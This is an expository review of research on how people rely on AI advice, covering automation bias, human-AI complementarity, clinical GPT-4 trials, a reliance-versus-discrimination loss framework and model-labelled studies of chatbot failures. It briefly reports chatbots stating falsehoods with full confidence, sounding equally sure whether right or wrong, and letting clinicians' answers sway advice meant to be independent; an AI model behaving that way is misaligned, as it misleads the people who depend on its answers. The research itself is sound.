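A wrong answer does harm only if somebody accepts it, so the harm requires both the model's error and the user's acceptance. The two are easy to tell apart in a study that plants errors in the model's advice, because the researchers know exactly what was wrong with the advice and the user makes the final decision. The answer's wording is a separate contribution that should be attributed to the design, since the developer chose how the model should sound and what the interface should show beside its answer.

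Researchers can measure how much wording contributes by giving people the same wrong answer in different words. Suppose that 10 people in 100 make a certain mistake without advice, 30 make it after plainly worded wrong advice, and 45 make it after the same advice in a chatty, confident style. Of those 45 mistakes, 10 would have happened anyway, 20 required the wrong advice, and 15 required the persuasive wording as well. Blaming all 45 on careless users would overlook the 15 that the developer could have prevented without making the model any more accurate.

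However, persuasive wording probably also makes people more willing to accept correct answers. Liao and Sundar could not observe this because their chatbot gave only false ones. If a model is usually right, a confident tone could do more good than harm. The stronger objection to the design is that the model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, although its internal probabilities often differ between the two cases.

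### How much harm at real error rates?

Planted-error studies contain far more errors than most people would tolerate in a product. The advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, and in half of the cases for the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice. Researchers need this many errors to measure an effect with a few dozen people, but the average scores are then a poor guide to ordinary use. If the advice in Pakistan had been wrong in one case out of 20, a loss of 28 points on each of those cases would have lowered the average by only 1.4 points.

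The flight simulator data allow a more useful calculation. The aid gained the students about 0.13 correct responses per ordinary event and cost them about 0.52 per event on which it failed. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, it does more good than harm as long as:

0.13 × (1 − *f*) > 0.52 × *f*

This holds until *f* reaches about 20%. In the experiment it was 12%, which is why the students did better with the aid overall. But the calculation treats all events as equally important, and a pilot's mistake of shutting down a healthy engine could matter more than a dozen correct button presses.

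It also assumes that people accept errors at the same rate however rare the errors are. Anthis and colleagues found that people rely less on a tool the more often they see it fail. People who encounter an error once a month may therefore be less alert to it than people who encounter one every few minutes in a laboratory. If so, planted-error studies overstate how often people see wrong advice but understate how likely they are to accept it.

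Trials in real clinics could help settle this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assistance. A program could tell the two sets of notes apart little better than chance, which counts against the idea that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong. One would also expect this result if the doctors had ignored the chatbot altogether, including when it was right.

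### Was it unreasonable to accept the advice?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the *weak* form, people follow the system without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In the *strong* form, they look at the evidence and follow the system anyway. The researchers regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as giving the system authority it has not earned.

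Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues as their example of strong bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own judgement with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as bias, so they judge each decision by its outcome, although the experts may have reasoned the same way in all 67. Deferring to this AI did make estimates worse more often than better, which is a fair criticism of the experts' general policy.

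Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that an expert who is unsure may be rational to defer to a system with a good record. They reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but then accepts an AI's high-risk rating, although he knows that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. He had a specific reason to distrust this rating, so the system's good general record is a poor excuse for accepting it. The example is convincing, but it depends on the officer knowing about the gap in the data. Few people who use a chatbot know of such a weakness affecting the question they are asking.

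They also hold that an error counts as automation bias only if the person could have found and understood contrary evidence with reasonable effort. The students in the flight simulator clearly could have. They estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they could check each one by glancing at a gauge on the same screen. Their failure to look is hard to defend, although they were taking part for course credit and a missed gauge had no consequences for them.

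By contrast, a layperson who asks a chatbot about a symptom may be able to get the contrary evidence only from a medical textbook she could not follow, or from a doctor who has no appointments until next week. If she accepts a wrong answer under those conditions, she has made a mistake, but by this definition she has not shown automation bias. The provider can change those conditions by putting a working check one click away from the answer, as Liao and Sundar did. Accepting the answer unchecked then becomes much harder to excuse.

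## Is the trouble too much trust, or not knowing when to trust?

People who accept a wrong answer may trust the AI too much in general, or they may trust it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might help people who trust them too much. But people who can't tell good answers from bad ones may respond to the warning by rejecting more of both. To find out which problem a group of users has, researchers compare its score with the best score possible with the same advice.

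### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare results across different tasks, they divided each difference in average scores by the typical spread of scores.

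On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But complementarity also requires them to beat the AI alone, and on average they scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better. The size of this shortfall depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
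| **Choosing between fixed options** | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| **Creating something open-ended** | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| **AI better than people** | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| **People better than AI** | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain on creative tasks may be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that people can hand over to the AI, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them. About 85% of the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from decision tasks, which are also closer to most information tasks.

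Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, then when only one of them was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time for reviews and 86% for birds. For the reviews, they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which was right in about 69% of such cases.

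Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. However, the results varied enormously between experiments, few of which can have involved chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, also point out that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, which gave them little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

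### The physicians who did no better with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with a language model. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

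The trial can't show that the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92%, while the physicians wrote their own, and nine of the 25 who had GPT-4 had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues mention prompting as a possible explanation. The 92% also comes from only three runs of the model, and the model's estimated lead over the physicians without GPT-4 has an uncertainty range of 2 to 30 points.

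In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up with 70 clinicians that removed most of the difference in prompting. They showed the clinicians how to paste each case into a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and could compare it with theirs. Clinicians who answered first scored 75% by themselves and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, and a group that consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different. When the clinicians who had answered first reconsidered their final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

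This suggests that much of the gap in the original trial came from what the physicians asked, although the two trials had different participants and the AI in the follow-up had special instructions. It also suggests the clinicians were fairly good at deciding when to change their minds, but they did not beat the AI.

Other trials have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to care for a patient, again with or without GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a more recent experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence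 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI also did about as well as the AI alone, though the margin of error was wide enough that either could be much better.

Bokov and colleagues also summarise the meta-analyses published in 2026, which found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varies widely, and the risk of bias is substantial. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, reached a similar conclusion about models that also read images. In medicine, therefore, AI usually helps doctors without producing complementarity.

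Doctors do have something to add. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined the diagnoses of physicians and language models by a statistical rule, so nobody had to decide whom to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in data with over 40,000 diagnoses, these combinations were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because the two make different mistakes. The information needed for complementarity was therefore available, at least in these cases.

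### Why counting accepted mistakes misleads

When people with AI score lower than the AI alone, they seem to underrely on it, because they would have done better by always following it. But when researchers sort these people's mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong suggestions, which looks like overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this contradiction results from the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

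The definition combines two judgments a person has to make, how often the AI is correct in general and whether it is correct this time. Someone can know the AI's overall accuracy exactly and still be unable to spot its mistakes. The definition also treats all of the person's wrong choices alike. If the AI's answer has a 51% chance of being right and the person's own answer has a 49% chance, the choice hardly matters, but a wrong one counts as much as it would if the chances were 95% and 5%.

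Guo and colleagues instead ask what the best possible policy would have gained. They treat the person as someone with two advisers, the AI and her own first judgement, who must follow one of them. Only the cases in which the two disagree matter. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which her final answer is the AI's. They then compare her actual score, B, with three others:

- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the score from always following whichever adviser is better overall.
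- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers and always follows the adviser more likely to be right.
- The *same-reliance benchmark*, Rₘ, is the best score that the ideal reasoner could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express the person's losses as shares of it:

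Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

*Reliance loss* is how much worse people's decisions are because they follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* is how much worse they are because people follow it in the wrong cases.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. One of them must be right each time, and the AI is right in 60. The person follows the AI in 70 cases and keeps her own answer in 30:

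| | AI was right | Person was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She followed the AI** | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| **She kept her own answer** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

She gets 48 + 18 = 66 answers right. Always following the AI would have given her 60, and choosing perfectly when to follow it would have given her all 100, which is 40 more.

To find the best score at her own reliance level, suppose that a perfect chooser also had to follow the AI 70 times. He would follow it in all 60 cases where it was right, but would then have to follow it in ten more where it was wrong. He would keep his own answer in the other 30 cases and be right in all of them, for a total of 90. The two losses are therefore:

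- Reliance loss: (100 − 90) / 40 = 10/40, or 25%
- Discrimination loss: (90 − 66) / 40 = 24/40, or 60%

The remaining 6/40, or 15%, is the gain she made over always following the AI. She achieved complementarity on these cases but missed most of the possible gain.

A researcher who only counted her mistakes would find that she accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected 12 right ones, and would probably conclude that she trusts the AI too much. She does follow it slightly too often, in 70 cases instead of 60. But suppose a warning makes her reject ten of those 70 answers at random. The AI was right in about seven of them, so her score falls from 66 to about 62. A warning helps her only if it makes her reject mainly wrong answers, and she can't reliably tell which answers are wrong.

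A person can trust the AI the right amount and still do worse than she did. If he followed it in exactly 60 cases but chose them at random, his reliance loss would be zero, but he would expect only 52 right answers, fewer than if he had always followed it.

The split between the two losses also depends on the order of the calculation, as with the weak and strong models and the vague and clear prompts. Guo and colleagues first imagine that the person chooses perfectly when to rely on the AI at her current reliance level, and then correct the level. If the level is corrected first, she gains nothing and may lose points, so better choices account for the whole improvement. She can recover her 25% reliance loss only once she can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

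### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data shared from earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people online to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw explanations for its top answer or its top two answers.

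People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no measurable improvement. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI. People had also gained only a small part of the possible improvement, which the original study could not show because it compared their results only with those of people alone and the AI alone.

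The reanalysis suggests that explanations should help people recognise the kinds of questions the AI gets wrong. Most explanations describe only how the AI reached its answer, and that account can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Lowering people's trust in the AI, for example by telling them its overall accuracy, would have made sense if overreliance had been the main problem.

In the other experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal reasoner would have gained only slightly by overruling it. Complementarity was therefore barely possible, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of it. People scored lower than the AI alone in every version. They would still have scored lower if they had followed the AI just as often but chosen perfectly when to do so,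 which means they followed it too rarely.

Lai and Tan had also found that people did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy. The reason is unclear, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review and so couldn't help people tell which answers to doubt. Small differences also look large because the formulas divide every loss by the tiny amount that an ideal reasoner could have gained.

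A third reanalysis shows that a design change can affect the two losses differently. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether a defendant would be arrested again, and some had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between these people and the rest. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that answering first brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI.

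### When the final answer beats both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when complementarity, which they call synergy, occurs. Assume first that the final answer never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Complementarity then requires two conditions:

- *Human correction*: when the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than the AI.
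- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final answer sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than the person.

The final answers differ from the AI's only where they side with the person, so they beat the AI exactly when the person is right in more than half of those cases. Likewise, they beat the person's first answers exactly when the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person follows it. In the example of the 100 disagreements, the person kept her own answer 30 times and was right in 18 and wrong in 12, so she got six more right than the AI. She followed the AI 70 times, and it was right in 48 and wrong in 22, so she got 26 more right than she had with her first answers.

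Campagner and colleagues show that if people sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agreed, the margin in each condition must be larger than the net number of right answers lost this way.

The two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for complementarity, but they only restate its definition for the cases where the person and the AI disagree. They don't explain why people meet them or fail to. They are useful in practice because a hospital could monitor them. If doctors' overrides are wrong more often than right, the hospital knows that the overrides are making the results worse.

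Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven sets of medical data in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Complementarity occurred in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too heavily on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

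The paper's own counts do not fit that explanation well. They show how often the clinicians sided with the AI when only one of the two was right, and they also make it possible to calculate Guo and colleagues' two losses, if one assumes that an ideal chooser would always pick the right side:

| | AI was right | Clinicians followed the AI | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Share of possible gain achieved |
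|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knee scans** | 56% | 13% | 97% | 19% | −16% |
| **Heart traces (ECG)** | 68% | 32% | 108% | 29% | −37% |
| **Bleeding risk, endoscopy** | 68% | 30% | 118% | 31% | −49% |
| **Inflammation, capsule endoscopy** | 57% | 26% | 73% | 31% | −4% |
| **Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy** | 45% | 27% | 39% | 54% | 6% |
| **Colorectal lesions, endoscopy** | 42% | 53% | 27% | 47% | 27% |
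| **Spinal X-rays** | 48% | 44% | 9% | 21% | 70% |

The first four rows are the cases without complementarity. The clinicians in these studies followed the AI in only 13% to 32% of the disagreements, although it was right in 56% to 68%, and most of their corrections were wrong. The negative figures in the last column mean that they would have done better by always following the AI. These clinicians trusted the AI too little, which is the opposite of what the name "dominance trap" suggests.

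Greater trust alone would not have solved the problem, though. If the clinicians had always followed the AI on the knee scans, they would have been right in only 284 of the 507 disagreements, compared with 248. The low discrimination loss in the same row is also misleading, because a doctor who never followthe AI would have no discrimination loss, having never chosen which cases to follow it on. When the clinicians did follow the AI on the knee scans, it was right 69% of the time, not much above its 56% across all disagreements.

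In the colitis and colorectal studies, where the clinicians were better than the AI, discrimination loss was larger than reliance loss. In the colorectal study, the clinicians followed the AI somewhat too often. These two endoscopy studies look more like Bansal's experiment, and the first four look more like Lai and Tan's. The seven data sets come from different groups of clinicians and AI systems, so they can't establish a general rule. They do suggest that people may give too little weight to an AI that is better than they are, and that when people and AI are more evenly matched, the main difficulty is telling which is right.

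### What the ideal reasoner knows

An ideal reasoner sets a very high standard. In the example of the 100 disagreements, the perfect chooser was right every time, which is possible only if something in each case reveals who is right. Suppose the best reasoner could get only 75 right from the available information. Then the person who got 66 right fell nine short of the best achievable score, and nobody could have closed the remaining 25-point gap to a perfect score.

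In the real data that Guo and colleagues use, every LSAT question or hotel review is different, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on questions exactly like a given one. They calculate two benchmarks. The upper one assumes the reasoner knows the pattern behind the outcomes, which makes people's losses look larger. The lower one groups similar cases and lets the reasoner choose only the best policy for each group. The main conclusions were the same with both. But Berger and colleagues report a related criticism by Hullman and colleagues: some experiments on AI advice don't give even an ideal decision-maker enough information to identify the right answer. It would be unfair to call people's mistakes in such an experiment a bias.

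The method also requires knowing what the person would have answered without the AI. Researchers can ask for that answer first, as they did in the seven medical studies, but Fogliato's results suggest that asking first changes how people rely on the AI. In ordinary use, a person often has no answer before asking the AI. The man with the sore calf had one, a pulled muscle, but he included it in his question and the chatbot never contradicted it.

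Conversations cause further trouble because the advice depends on the user. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before it considered the clinician's answers, but saw signs in the transcripts that those answers influenced it anyway, so its advice may not have been an independent second opinion. A chatbot may also mention several possible answers, as the ones in the Oxford study usually did, or change its answer after a follow-up question, which makes it unclear what would count as following its advice. The two losses suit a system that gives one recommendation on a fixed question much better than they suit a chat.

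### Who can reduce discrimination loss?

Discrimination loss is sometimes the user's fault. A user who could check an answer with one click and doesn't may lose points that checking would have saved. But people can choose well which answers to trust only if right and wrong answers look different to them. If a chatbot gives both in the same confident prose, even a careful user can't tell them apart unless she can judge the subject herself.

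Guo and colleagues note that people can misjudge how likely the AI is to be right or how likely they are to be right themselves, and that these problems need different remedies. A developer could address misjudgements about the AI by showing how reliable it is on the kind of question being asked. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues studied already provide some of this information. To correct misjudgements about themselves, people need to know how well they usually do at the task, which a test or an employer's records could show.

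Designers can also change which mistakes people notice by varying the format of the advice, as Spitzer and colleagues found. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a model to point out evidence that the decision-maker has likely missed. In a test on content moderation, a direct prediction contained the most useful information in theory, but the results suggested that people may need signals they can interpret to make better decisions.

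To find out how much of the loss a group of users could have avoided, researchers could build a simple statistical rule that uses only what the users saw, such as the case, the wording of the answer and any confidence score. They could then test on new cases how well the rule chooses between the AI's answer and the user's own. If it does much better than the users, they overlooked useful cues, and practice or more care might help. If it does no better, the screen probably didn't contain enough cues, and the developer would have to supply them. The rule might miss something that an expert would notice, so a poor result would not prove that the users couldn't have chosen better. Without such a test, a large discrimination loss shows that people followed the AI in the wrong cases, but not that they could have known which cases those were.

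## What do records of real conversations show about where things go wrong?

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and often decide what the AI will get wrong. Ordinary conversations have no answer key, so researchers have to judge whether one failed before they can ask why. Librarians faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they began to search the medical literature by computer.

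### Sorting failed searches by hand

In *MEDLARS*, Lancaster (1969) evaluated the US National Library of Medicine's computerised search service. A doctor or researcher sent in a request, a member of staff turned it into a search formula, and the computer looked for articles with matching index terms. Lancaster studied 299 requests from people who needed the results for their work. Each person judged a random sample of 25 to 30 articles from their search results. To find out what the searches had missed, Lancaster also collected relevant articles from other sources, including articles the person already knew, and checked whether the search had found them.

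The searches had missed 797 of these relevant articles, and they had retrieved 3,038 irrelevant ones. For each failure, Lancaster examined the article's full text, its index terms, the original request, the search formula and the person's reasons for rejecting the article, and then decided on "the prime cause or causes". Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, gives the shares:

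| | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Indexing** (the terms staff gave an article) | 37% | 13% |
| **Index language** (the fixed vocabulary of terms) | 10% | 36% |
| **Searching** (the formula staff wrote) | 35% | 32% |
| **User–system interaction** (how well the request conveyed what the person needed) | 25% | 17% |

The first column adds up to 107% because Lancaster attributed some missed articles to more than one cause. Value judgements accounted for the remaining 2% of the irrelevant articles.

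User–system interaction is the closest of these categories to a prompting failure. It's fair that the category isn't named as the user's error, since the library's staff could have asked people what they meant. Three-quarters of the missed articles involved no such problem, so most were missed because of work the users never saw.

The shares also depend on who searches. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* reports that in the slightly earlier Cranfield study of indexing methods, search mistakes caused 17% of failures when the project's own staff searched, but 37% when the searchers were technical staff, the system's intended users.

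This kind of analysis is very slow by hand. Each Cranfield failure took one to two hours to analyze, and at that rate Lancaster's 3,835 failures would have taken one person two to four years. Saracevic wrote in 2008 that researchers had given it up, mostly because it was complex and time-consuming and "CANNOT be done by a computer". Language models now do it for hundreds of thousands of conversations, though how well is much less clear.

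### Friction in half of all conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Stanford University researchers Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 randomly sampled conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Language models answered a set of questions about each conversation, and an Anthropic tool called Clio grouped similar answers into clusters. The researchers saw only the clusters, to protect users' privacy.

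The researchers looked for *friction*, which they define as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal. It occurred in 49.7% of conversations, and it had these sources:

| | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| **The user** (nearly always a request that left something out) | 19.4% |
| **The model** (mostly limits on what it could do, or made-up content) | 38.6% |
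| **Both** (an unclear request that the model then misinterpreted) | 42.0% |

Users alone caused about a fifth of the cases (first row). Including the shared cases in the last row, users contributed to 61.4% and the model to 80.6%. Splitting the shared cases equally would give users about 40% and the model about 60%, though an equal split is only a convention. Many of the shared cases would count as model errors if answering a clarifying question from the model would have been worth the user's time. The clusters don't show how often that was so, because they don't record how much harm each wrong guess could have done.

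Friction is also broader than failure. It includes links that the chatbot could not open and misunderstandings that the two sides cleared up in a message or two. Longer conversations have more room for friction, and those about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial tasks. Friction in serious work therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either side performed worse. The figures cover programming and creative work as well as information tasks.

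### Does it help to challenge the model?

Users tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Shao and colleagues also classified the friction in each conversation as productive, unproductive or mixed, counting it as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output.

Friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler, and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. It was unproductive in 19.8% of cases where users changed only the wording of a request, and in 40.4% where they tried again after removing an image. Rewording did less well than challenging the model's reasoning, but the gap may be small, because as many as 80.2% of rewordings could have been productive, depending on how many were mixed.

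Even a large gap would not prove that challenging the model works better. People who challenge the model's reasoning have usually understood it well enough to find a weak point, and they might have done well whatever they tried. They also face different problems, since a model can often correct a faulty step in an argument, but rewording a request won't let it open a file it can't read.

Some of the measured success may also come from how the labels are defined. If a user "corrects a factual error", the labelling model has already classified that user as right, whereas a user who wrongly disputes a fact would presumably get another label. If the chatbot accepts a mistaken objection, the conversation may still look productive, because the labelling model uses only the transcript. A fair test would randomly suggest one strategy or the other to users when friction arises, then compare their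 final answers with known correct ones.

### Failures that nobody mentions

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) searched 100,000 English conversations for failures that users showed no sign of noticing. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

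Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these, the user showed no sign that anything was wrong. Users visibly reacted in 12%, and in the other 9% they reacted to some problems but not to others. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stopped writing although the problem seemed unsolved. In another common pattern, the chatbot gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't meant to ask. In a third, it stated something false with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

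The 79% is high partly because the conversations were short. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so the record couldn't include a reaction. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible reaction, which is a better estimate of how often people let a problem pass when they keep writing. Users who didn't react weren't necessarily fooled. They may have spotted the mistake and gone to a search engine, or they may have got what they needed.

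Whatever users' reasons for staying silent, a company that judges its chatbot by complaints will miss most of these failures and get a biased sample of the rest. Visible reactions were most over-represented in software development, probably because programmers soon find out when their code doesn't run, while someone with a legal or medical question may not find out for months that the answer was wrong.

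Complaints can even fall while a chatbot makes more errors. Suppose that users complain about half of obvious errors and a tenth of subtle ones (the figures are invented). A chatbot that makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones in a thousand conversations will receive 34 complaints. If a new version makes 20 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, it will receive only 20 complaints, although the total number of errors has risen from 100 to 120.

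People who searched document collections had a similar blind spot, because they couldn't see what a search left out. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* describes a study by Blair and Maron in which the lawyers defending a large company in a lawsuit thought they were finding 75% of the relevant documents but were finding only 20%. It also quotes Saracevic and Kantor, who found that people were more satisfied with a search when it returned fewer irrelevant results, but that missing relevant ones made no significant difference to their satisfaction.

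### The same requests on newer models

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof gave the requests from 2,000 single-request conversations to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The users' wording stayed the same, as in the prompt replay with image generators, so the improvement must come from the models or from how the labelling model judged them. If the labels are right, better models cut failures by at least three-quarters, even though the requests were just as vague. Better requests might have prevented some of the same failures.

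Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user ever saw the new answers. The result therefore can't show whether people today would notice newer models' mistakes.

The measured drop in failures may also be larger than the real one. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the models that wrote the original answers, which should help it find their mistakes. But the new answers it judged came from itself and from models at about its level. A model that has learned something false is unlikely to mark the same falsehood as an error.

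### How reliable are the labels?

Potts and Sudhof checked the labels by comparing Opus 4.6's with GPT-5.4's. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86% of decisions about whether and how a conversation had failed. The researchers then had models tag each conversation for specific events, such as a factual error or a user's complaint, and had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge it from a summary of those tags, without seeing the text. Agreement rose to 94%, and the researchers adopted this method.

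However, two annotators who see the same summary will agree more often than two who each interpret a long conversation. If the summary misses a mistake, both will probably miss it. Agreement therefore shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

The tags themselves are less consistent, and some of the weakest are the ones that matter most for dividing up responsibility. The table uses *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance:

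| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acknowledges a correction** | 98% | 0.81 |
| **User corrects the AI** | 98% | 0.70 |
| **User's request is ambiguous** | 81% | 0.52 |
| **AI makes a factual error** | 85% | 0.49 |
| **AI answers without clarifying the request** | 63% | 0.21 |
| **AI makes a silent assumption** | 81% | 0.20 |

The models' labels agree well on events that appear explicitly in the text, such as a user's correction. They agree much less on whether the chatbot should have asked something first. Agreement on that tag was 63%, not much better than the roughly 53% expected if each model had assigned the tag at random, but just as often. Yet this judgement separates a prompting failure from a model error when a request is vague.

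Shao and colleagues had less opportunity to check their labels. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a language model's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote its instructions until it got all ten right on every question. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other conversations, because they had fitted the instructions to those ten. Even with ten new conversations, a labeller that is right only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check any labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

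The instructions may also have influenced the shares, because their four examples of how to name a cause of friction are also the four main causes in the results: "User underspecification", "AI hallucination", "Mutual misalignment" and "AI capability limit".

More careful labelling would still not reveal what a user wanted or knew. In the case of the man with the sore calf, the record would contain a question about a pulled muscle, sensible advice on treating one, and no complaint. A labelling model would probably label the conversation a success. The facts he left out are also missing from the transcript, so the most serious prompting failures can be the hardest to find. By contrast, Lancaster had the users' judgements of what was relevant, and the researchers who read the 30 Oxford transcripts knew the full scenario behind each one.

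Later researchers studying library searches dealt with this by interviewing people. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* describes a 1989 project in which researchers asked health professionals about their searches of MEDLINE, the successor to MEDLARS, and matched their accounts with the computer's logs. One health professional found only records indicating that a medical procedure was safe and missed those reporting deaths, but the search would have looked successful from the log alone.

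### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers have a similar problem with agents, where several models often work together over many steps. When the final result is wrong, they have to find the step that caused the error. In *automated failure attribution*, a language model searches the transcript for the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this on transcripts in which the decisive mistake was already known. Three of the best models scored as follows:

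| | Right step, short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Right step, long transcripts (29 steps) | Right agent, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 51% | 36% | 82% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 46% | 39% | 79% |

The models were much better at naming the agent responsible than at finding the exact mistake. Small differences between the models mean little, because the percentages for the long transcripts correspond to a test set of only 28.

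Some of the difficulty may be that models don't use everything they pick up from the transcript. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. The classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model itself found it in at most 14% when asked.

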